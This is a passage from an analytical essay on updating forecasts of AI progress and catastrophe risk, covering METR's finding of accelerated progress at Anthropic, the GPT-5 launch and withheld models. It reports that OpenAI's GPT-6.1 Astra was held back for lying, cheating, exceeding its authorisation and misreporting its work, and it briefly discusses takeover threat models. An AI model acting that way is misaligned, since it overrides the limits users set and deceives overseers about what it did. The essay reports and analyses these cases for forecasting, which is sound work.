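| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | The old rate returns |
| An unusually large increase in computing power for training | Mythos keeps its lead, but the next gains are slower |
| Models have learned general skills for long tasks | Fast gains continue on tests of such tasks |
| AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more productive | Fast gains continue, and the company's research visibly speeds up |

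Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. On a steady trend with the noise assumed earlier, a gain of 7 points or more has a 4% chance of occurring in any one quarter, but a 39% chance of occurring at least once in three years. Mythos also cost customers about five times as much, which suggests it was a much larger model.

Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on the ECI, which seemed to conflict with the AECI. A commenter on the post pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's AECI figures, so both results came from the same data. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the trend across all companies, as we would expect if Anthropic were catching up.

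Todd also said in advance that if Mythos represented six months of progress, its 80% time horizon should be about six hours. METR measured just over three hours, about half that. This is only moderate evidence against the faster reading, because the error in such a measurement can be close to a factor of two.

### METR's evidence for a doubled rate

By November METR had a full year of data. Its researchers had not expected a large acceleration. According to the German reprint by uncutnews.ch, they reasoned that research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, and that progress depends on growth in computing power. They concluded that a much faster pace would require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, at least on well-specified tasks.

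The speed-up is less clear from public models alone. thezvi says those models also fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up on the AECI from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

Luck is a poor explanation of this result. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the measured growth about 3,000 times as likely under a doubled rate as under an unchanged one. This would raise a forecaster's credence in a doubling from 10% to over 99%. But she should not rely on that ratio, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that the comparison itself is misleading. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that such a problem would have produced the same figure without a lasting change, the ratio is at most about 20, which would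 raise her credence to at most about 69%.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later acceleration look larger. For example, if Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year while the best models from any company gained 14, a gain of 19 points a year now would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only 1.4 times the field's earlier rate. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up to the field. METR also warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, the same kind on which Epoch AI had found the earlier acceleration. But METR says it could have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and because the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

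### Why METR credits AI

The cause of the acceleration matters for what happens next, because AI that speeds up research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

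Ruling out one explanation makes the others more likely. If a forecaster had given 40% to AI, 30% to training compute and 30% to everything else, ruling out training compute would raise AI to 57% and everything else to 43%. She would need further evidence to go higher. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding need not contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments.

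Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as the researchers' own work, their productivity has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about 10 times.

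Anthropic's staff report something close to this. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

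Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Under Cotra's simplest assumptions, a doubling of researchers' output would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of a doubling is a minimum from several months earlier, so it neither establishes nor rules out a tenfold gain by October.

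Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is much weaker.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, so if AI help were enough to double the pace at any leading company, OpenAI should show a similar increase. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, compared with a 90% increase for Anthropic.

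These two percentages are not strictly comparable. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but the OpenAI figure is measured against a trend for the whole field. That trend also covers most of the same months, so it includes part of any recent acceleration. An average over more than a year can also hide a late change. If OpenAI's rate had stayed at 14 points a year for four quarters and doubled in the fifth, the average would have been 16.8, slightly more than OpenAI reported. A forecaster who wants to know whether the pace has just changed needs the quarterly figures.

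As a rough check on the size of the effect, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Under Cotra's simplest assumptions, that would speed up overall progress by 15% to 20%, close to the 17% in the index. The match may be a coincidence, since a team that loses 40% of its people doesn't necessarily lose 40% of its output. But the calculation shows that staff can value agents highly while overall progress speeds up only a little.

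Researchers at OpenAI also said that AI played a limited role in developing ideas. The Russian article reports that those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

OpenAI's data on that first stage, *pretraining*, look more like a change in the rate of progress. The models' ability to predict text stayed flat for a long stretch that ended with GPT-5.2. Zvi notes a huge leap from there to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to the next internal model. He thinks this should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little text for the test.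 Even if the leap is real, the data do not show whether AI, larger models or new methods caused it.

### Growth on real tasks

Naam's data on real research tasks inside AI companies add another reason for doubt. OpenAI's 80% horizon on these tasks grew so slowly from June to October that its gap with benchmark horizons is widening. The size of the gap, a factor of 33, is not by itself evidence of how fast progress is, since both horizons would grow at the same rate if the factor stayed constant. Naam can't show a widening gap for Google, which published figures for only one period.

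The choice of 80% also affects the measured growth. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. In March, they had succeeded on only 23% of tasks half as long. So at success rates of around a quarter to a third, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved quickly at sometimes completing long tasks, but slowly at completing shorter ones reliably. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could have raised or lowered the measured growth.

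Anthropic has not published comparable data on real tasks, so outsiders can't check whether its faster growth on the AECI extends to such tasks. For now, a forecaster should keep separate credences for Anthropic and for the field. Suppose that before OpenAI's report she gave 60% to the claim that AI help now roughly doubles the pace of progress at any leading company that relies on it. If she thinks a result as modest as OpenAI's is three times as likely when that claim is false as when it is true, her credence should fall to 33%. Her credence that Anthropic sped up should fall much less, because OpenAI's figures are only weak evidence about Anthropic's benchmark scores.

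## Disappointing releases and progress that does not arrive

If a new model's success would make a forecaster more worried, its failure must make her less worried. For a given rise in worry, the fall must be larger the more strongly she expected success, because the possible rise and the possible fall, each weighted by its probability, must balance. Suppose a success would raise her credence in catastrophe by 2 points. If she gave success an 80% chance, a failure must lower her credence by 8 points. If she gave it a 20% chance, a failure should lower it by only half a point.

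### Six months of silence

Progress can also fail to arrive without any launch to disappoint people. Suppose word gets out that a company has made a breakthrough, and a forecaster gives this a 50% chance of being true. If the breakthrough is real, she thinks it has a 10% chance each month of showing up in a product, a paper or a test result. If it isn't, nothing will show up. A real breakthrough would stay out of sight for six months with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so after six silent months her credence should be

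(0.5 × 0.53) / (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.35

The first month in which nothing happens lowers her probability only from 50% to 47%, but a full year of such months lowers it to 22%. Someone who updates only when something happens will never make this revision.

The answer depends heavily on the 10% monthly figure. If she had expected a 30% chance each month, six months of silence would have lowered her estimate to 11%. If a real breakthrough needed nine months of work before outsiders could see it, six months of silence would be no evidence. She should choose the figure when she first hears the claim and allow for secrecy. If there is a 30% chance that the company would never reveal a real breakthrough, six silent months leave her at 40%, and further silence can't take her below 23%.

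### GPT-5 and the claim that it refuted the forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. He had also told a podcaster that GPT-5 made him feel "useless relative to the AI". The journalist Garrison Lovely called GPT-5 the most hyped AI release of all time in an MIT Technology Review article, the opening of which appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

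The GPT-5 launch went badly. The model had technical bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. Users also found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Altman soon admitted that the launch had gone badly, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. GPT-5 had record benchmark scores, but many people felt it was a step backward in daily use. Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that by late August, Altman was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term.

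Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He said those narratives had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking each other and were developing different strengths. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

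Sacks named a prediction that could fail, but how much its failure matters depends on when people expected the take-off. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance to a take-off by the end of 2030, with 2 of those 30 points on the period before August 2025. When August came without one, her credence should have fallen to 28/98, or 28.6%. If she had put 15 of the 30 points on that period, it should have fallen to 15/85, or about 18%. Close competition is only weak evidence about later years, because the lead was supposed to open up once AI did much of the research. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes Sacks' own caveat that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change". Krishnan's claim was harder to defend, since he gave no date by which "imminent" AGI should have arrived.

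### What GPT-5 scored

GPT-5's scores were close to what the trends implied. The table projects forward from the scores of o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. The projections assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months and that the ECI rises by 14 points a year.

| Measure | o3 | Projection for August 2025 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, original tasks | 94 minutes | 140 minutes | 138 minutes |
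| METR's 50% horizon, tasks revised in 2026 | 121 minutes | 180 minutes | 214 minutes |
| ECI | 147 | 151 | 150 |

The horizons come from METR (2026). Its interval for GPT-5 on the revised tasks, 117 to 480 minutes, includes o3's score. But the two models attempted the same tasks, so their estimates share much of the error, and the comparison is more reliable than the interval suggests. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend".

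The ECI is less informative here. Epoch AI calculated the 14-point trend later, using results from after GPT-5, and non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the projection would have been 149, so GPT-5's score could not distinguish between the two rates.

GPT-5 seemed disappointing partly because people compared its release with GPT-4's. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. But OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the public had already seen most of the second gain. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered using the name for three of those models. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", people would have judged the same progress differently.

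The name also misled people about how much computing power had gone into the model. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much for pretraining as the model before. GPT-5 had no such increase, and Altman said OpenAI had aimed mainly for usefulness and low cost. Someone who had expected another hundredfold increase therefore learned something about OpenAI's plans, but very little about what such an increase would achieve.

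### A measured downward revision

Some people did have reason to revise their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had considered very fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, perhaps enough for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but much too slow to reach eight hours by then. He lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

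The first cut implies that what he saw in 2025 was about half as likely if automation would come by 2029 as if it would not. The averaging rule offers a further check. If he had given very fast progress a 20% chance, then seeing it should have taken him to 65%, because

0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%

If he would not have raised his estimate nearly that high, he either thought fast progress was more than 20% likely or cut it too much. The second cut was smaller partly because steady progress also made him more confident in extrapolating the trend over several years.

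One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have kept small to make it cheap to run. This would be a good objection if he had updated on GPT-5 alone, but he was using evidence from the whole year.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, GPT-5 ranked first of 136 on the ECI at its release and has since dropped to 71st of 242, while the best score has risen from 150 to 173. These results contradict the conclusion that progress was over, but they don't make Greenblatt's cut a mistake, since a consistent forecaster can expect some of her updates to reverse.

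### The sceptics' best case

The sceptics' argument about pretraining was stronger than their argument from the botched launch. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport pointed out that the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining. If its returns were fading, companies would have to rely on later stages of training, which might bring only modest gains. Greenblatt partly agreed. He thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining. He also warned that the returns from reinforcement learning might diminish.

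OpenAI's text-prediction data later supported Newport's view of pretraining. There was also evidence that the benchmarks overstated the models' abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* notes METR's finding that working code is often not fit to use as is. GPT-5 scored only 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to be easy for people.

AI kept improving after Newport asked whether it was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". Later training brought large gains even while pretraining stalled, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 is now 96%. The doubt about how well AI does everyday work has held up better, since Naam's data from inside AI companies still show a wide gap between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks.

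Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that projections of imminent AGI had always been "widely off the mark". That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted AGI by 2025, but forecasts for 2027 or 2030 have not yet failed. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that almost all of the doomers' predictions have been wrong. To show that, Mock would have to score all their forecasts, including those that turned out too cautious.

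### Models that exist but do not appear

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*).

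A forecaster who had predicted this release was wrong about what the public would be able to use, but not necessarily about what OpenAI could build. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when they know only that a value lies beyond some limit. If a five-year medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that those patients survived for at least five years. They would underestimate survival if they assumed that those patients died on the last day. Similarly, the best score of any public model is only a lower limit on what the best existing model could score.

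To handle censoring, the forecaster has to count every way a capable model could fail to appear. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will have a model of a certain strength by the end of October. If it does, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will release the model by then and a 40% chance that it will hold it back or use it only internally. If no such model is released by then and she learns nothing else, her credence that the company has one should fall to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If she had ignored the possibility of a hidden model, her credence would have fallen to zero.

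An announcement that the company is withholding a model is different evidence from silence. Suppose a company with a model that strong would make such an announcement 10% of the time, and a company with only a weaker model would do so 4% of the time. The announcement would raise her credence from 50% to 71%, even though nothing has been released.

The simplest statistical methods for censored data assume that whether a value is hidden does not depend on its size, which is doubtful for AI models. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra's problem came partly from its improvements. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not to give up easily at an obstacle, and it sometimes went too far to finish a task. If companies hold back models for such reasons, public scores may understate progress most when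 progress is fastest. The opposite bias is also possible, since a company with a mediocre model might prefer to call it too dangerous to release. A model that misleads users about what it has done is also less useful, so some of the expected improvement may not have been real.

Withholding a model often only delays public access to its abilities. Origo reports that OpenAI may use GPT-6.1 Astra's base to train later models, and by November OpenAI was describing the work behind GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also had a stronger model than GPT-5 when it released GPT-5. A month earlier, an experimental model that the public could not use had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

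But a forecaster cannot blame every disappointing release on censoring. If she says after each one that companies have something much better internally, she should attach a probability to that claim and lower it the longer nothing better appears. She should also decide what would count against the claim, such as an outside assessor with access to the company's internal models finding nothing unusual.

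### Failures, delays and double standards

People who fear AI may treat its successes as evidence for their view and its failures only as delays. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (EA is effective altruism) criticizes forecasters for repeatedly postponing their predictions, and notes that Metaculus's date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. It says there is no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment becomes a repeat of the same mistake.

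Probability theory gives a partial rule for updating when expected progress does not arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI by the end of 2027, 35% to 2028–2035, and 25% to later or never. If 2027 ends without AGI, the other two probabilities should rise in proportion, to 58% and 42%. If she says 75% and 25% instead, she has moved all 40 points into the next period and treated the failure purely as a delay. That would be reasonable only if she had also learned something that favoured the next period, such as that a chip shortage had held up a project that was otherwise on course.

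A related excuse for not updating is that the dates never mattered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of the people Lovely interviewed had lengthened their timelines slightly without becoming less committed to their cause. Russell can consistently hold that AGI would be just as dangerous if it came later. But anyone whose credence in catastrophe by 2040 rose when GPT-4 impressed them should have been prepared to lower it if GPT-5 fell short of their expectations.

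Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and treat failures as evidence but successes as hype. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding further gains implausible at each GPT level since 2019. Alexander is writing as an angry opponent, so his summary of Pinker's views needs checking, but the error he describes is easy to make. A sceptic who cited GPT-5's 10% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of a deep limitation can't dismiss the later 96% without evidence that it came from contamination or some other fault.

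People can overreact to AI releases in either direction. In *GPT-5*, thezvi called that model's launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because he thought people had earlier been too impressed by r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and were now too dismissive of OpenAI for similar reasons. A forecaster can check whether she treats missing evidence consistently. If she mentions unreleased models whenever a launch disappoints her, she should be just as quick to mention the developer's choice of benchmarks when a launch impresses her.

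## How faster progress bears on the probability of catastrophe

News about arrival alone could have raised Carlsmith's 5% to no more than 8%, because his calculation used a single risk figure for every arrival date before 2070. A forecaster who thinks that advanced AI would be more dangerous if it came early needs a figure for each date. Her credence in catastrophe is then a sum over the possible dates:

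P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival in period t) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period t)

Suppose she divides the future into an early, a middle and a late period, and gives them a 20%, 40% and 40% chance of being when advanced AI arrives. She puts the risk at 30% if it comes early, when nobody has had long to make it safe, at 20% in the middle period and at 10% if it comes late. Her total is

0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 18%

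A year of fast progress then persuades her that the chances are 40%, 40% and 20%, and her total becomes

0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%

She has doubled her credence in early arrival, from 20% to 40%, but her credence in catastrophe has risen by only 4 points, from 14% to 18%. She moved 20 points of probability from dates with a 10% risk to dates with a 30% risk, and 20% of that 20-point difference in risk is 4 points. The news had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for early arrival and 1.3 for catastrophe. Even if she became certain that AI would arrive early, her credence in catastrophe would rise only to 30%.

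She should have expected no change in her credence in catastrophe on average. If she had given the fast year a one in four chance, the other outcomes would have to lower her credence by an average of 1.3 points to offset this rise.

### What changes the size of the effect

The result depends on how steeply the risk falls with time. This table applies the same change in dates to forecasters with different views, and assumes that any catastrophe happens in the period when the AI arrives:

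| Risk if AI arrives early / middle / late | Total risk before and after the news | Risk within the early period, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% / 10% | 18% → 22% | 6% → 12% |
| 50% / 20% / 5% | 20% → 29% | 10% → 20% |
| 20% / 20% / 20% | 20% → 20% | 4% → 8% |
| 10% / 20% / 30% | 22% → 18% | 2% → 4% |
| 30% / 20% / 10%, but the news raises the 30% to 45% | 18% → 28% | 6% → 18% |

Someone who thinks the arrival date makes no difference should not change her total, and someone who thinks delay is dangerous should become less worried. The effect is larger if some of the probability moved to early arrival comes from futures in which advanced AI never arrives. Moving 20 points from "never" to "early" would add 6 points to the first forecaster's total.

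In the last row, the news changes her estimate of the risk as well as the date. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the time between the first AI that can do research and AI far beyond human ability might shrink from years to months, and she may think this makes early arrival more dangerous. Of the 10-point rise, 4 points come from the change in dates and 6 from the change in risk. She needs a separate reason for those 6 points, and should check that her original 30% did not already assume such a short interval.

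Her figures also don't show what a government would achieve by delaying the AI. Early arrival may be riskier partly because it tends to happen in futures where companies race recklessly, and a law that postponed the AI might leave those companies just as reckless. She can still use the 30% to update, because updating doesn't depend on why early arrival and catastrophe are correlated.

### Catastrophe by a given year

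Faster progress almost automatically raises the probability of catastrophe before a fixed date. In every row of the table, the risk within the early period at least doubles, even for the forecaster who now thinks catastrophe less likely overall. Someone who reports only her estimate for the next few years can therefore seem twice as worried when she only expects the same overall risk to come earlier, though she may still have good reason to act sooner.

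The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates for several dates. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked its panel about an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, a definition that leaves out a takeover with few deaths. It described two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these probabilities:

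| Disaster by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is still 5 in 2100. If faster progress only made the same danger arrive sooner, the ratio should shrink towards 1 as the slow world caught up. Either the experts think speed itself adds danger, or they think a world with slow progress until 2030 may not build such powerful AI this century.

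These ratios are large, but they imply modest updates. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores everything between the two scenarios. If news raised her credence in rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her credence in this kind of disaster would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%.

Faster AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics, but the experts' answers show little sign that they expect this. With rapid progress they put the risk of a disaster this large from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress they attributed roughly 30% of the total to AI, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5% for everything else. (Medians from separate questions do not subtract exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

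### Less time to prepare

In their written answers, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. The same worry applies to *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Founders of a safety organisation can be expected to say this. Geoffrey Irving, interviewed by Reed (2026), was more guarded. He thinks the AI companies' plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI passes human level, which he thinks could happen within two to three years.

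How much time safety researchers lose depends on whether AI speeds them up too. Suppose that at the old pace, safety research needs six more years and advanced AI is also six years away. If AI companies start to move twice as fast, the AI arrives in three years. Safety researchers will finish in time if they also work twice as fast, but if they work only 1.3 times as fast, they will have done less than four of the six years' work. The second case seems more likely at present, because in METR's November tests, models had yet to design a useful AI evaluation, and designing evaluations is a large part of safety research.

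Outside checks do not automatically speed up when AI development does. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster generation of models leaves less time to verify that one model is safe before it helps to build the next. During METR's 11-week investigation, Anthropic, at twice its old pace, made about 22 weeks' worth of progress. Anthropic has also planned to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor its own AI development more fully, by the time AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached that point. By early November, as Cotra notes, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

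Governments may be slower still. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. But two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Although this didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models, it suggests that a government can act within days when it wants to.

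### Reasons why speed might not add danger

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Coordination would be easier because fewer companies and countries could build it. There would also be less idle hardware. If chips pile up while AI software lags, a later breakthrough could run on all of them at once and produce a sudden jump.

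Both arguments lose some force if a fast arrival is followed by even faster progress. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so the cause seems to be better software. That can spread quickly across chips that companies already own. The argument about coordination has some support. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Having few developers also helps only while others can't steal their models.

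Early, weaker AI might cause a disaster small enough to survive but frightening enough to make people act. Some of the institute's forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If one happens, there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. But together these imply only about a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031, so if advanced AI arrives in 2027, it will probably arrive before the warning.

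Gradual progress does not guarantee enough time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes that you still wouldn't want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. People might see plenty of warnings in those years and still not agree on a response.

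AI could also supply defences. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends speeding up tools that improve human judgement, help groups cooperate or counter particular threats, and argues that even small speed-ups could be decisive. It acknowledges that general AI progress limits how much sooner anyone can build these tools. This argument supports building defensive tools before dangerous ones, and speeding up everything would not achieve that order. The think tank IFP similarly proposes that, if automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing power and staff to new applications of existing AI, or to work that makes further automation safer.

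The arguments that faster progress adds danger seem stronger for the acceleration reported in November, because it came from software and left little time for warnings or new institutions. They are weaker for someone who expects a long plateau after the first very capable systems. A forecaster cannot derive the 30% and 10% in the first example from either set of arguments, so those numbers remain her own judgement.

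### The acceleration pilot

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to measure how people connect the pace of AI with its consequences. The respondents were ten superforecasters and eight people the survey called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, as measured by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert said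 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

They then answered again, supposing that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. If one person went from 8% to 18%, her likelihood ratio would be 2.5. If she had given AI a 30% chance of passing this test, a failure should lower her 8% to 3.7%. Both groups thought that success on tasks lasting a day would be weak evidence, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

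The two groups therefore nearly agreed on what such a result would imply about the pace of AI, but disagreed about the consequences. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher. If both had doubled, for example, the experts would have gone from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters from 0.4% to 0.8%.

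In their explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical obstacles and human intervention. The survey's events are also poor substitutes for catastrophe in the usual sense, since energy use could double because people had become much richer. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, about twice the old pace over one year, is well below the survey's threshold, as far as the two measures can be compared.

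### From faster progress to the warnings of November 2026

When Kokotajlo wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry", he and Lifland had added several premises to METR's finding. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also thought China could probably steal its training method, and perhaps the model itself. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

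METR's estimate of the pace of progress is not evidence for any of the premises about alignment or theft. Kokotajlo already held similar views in an earlier interview with Rodriguez, when his median for AGI was 2029. He expected competition between the US and China to override safety, and thought the default path would end terribly without extreme luck. If he already gave every early date a high risk, the report mainly made him expect the danger sooner and need not have raised his total estimate of the risk much. Lifland's fear of losing control within 3 to 12 months is likewise about a fixed date. A reader who doesn't share their premises can accept the new dates and be much less worried.

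Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasoned from a doubled pace of progress to researchers working perhaps ten times as fast, and then to a feedback loop in which better AI speeds them up further. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones quotes her as expecting that AI systems produced by this loop could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". For these capabilities to lead to a catastrophe, the systems would also have to turn against people, or someone would have to use them against people.

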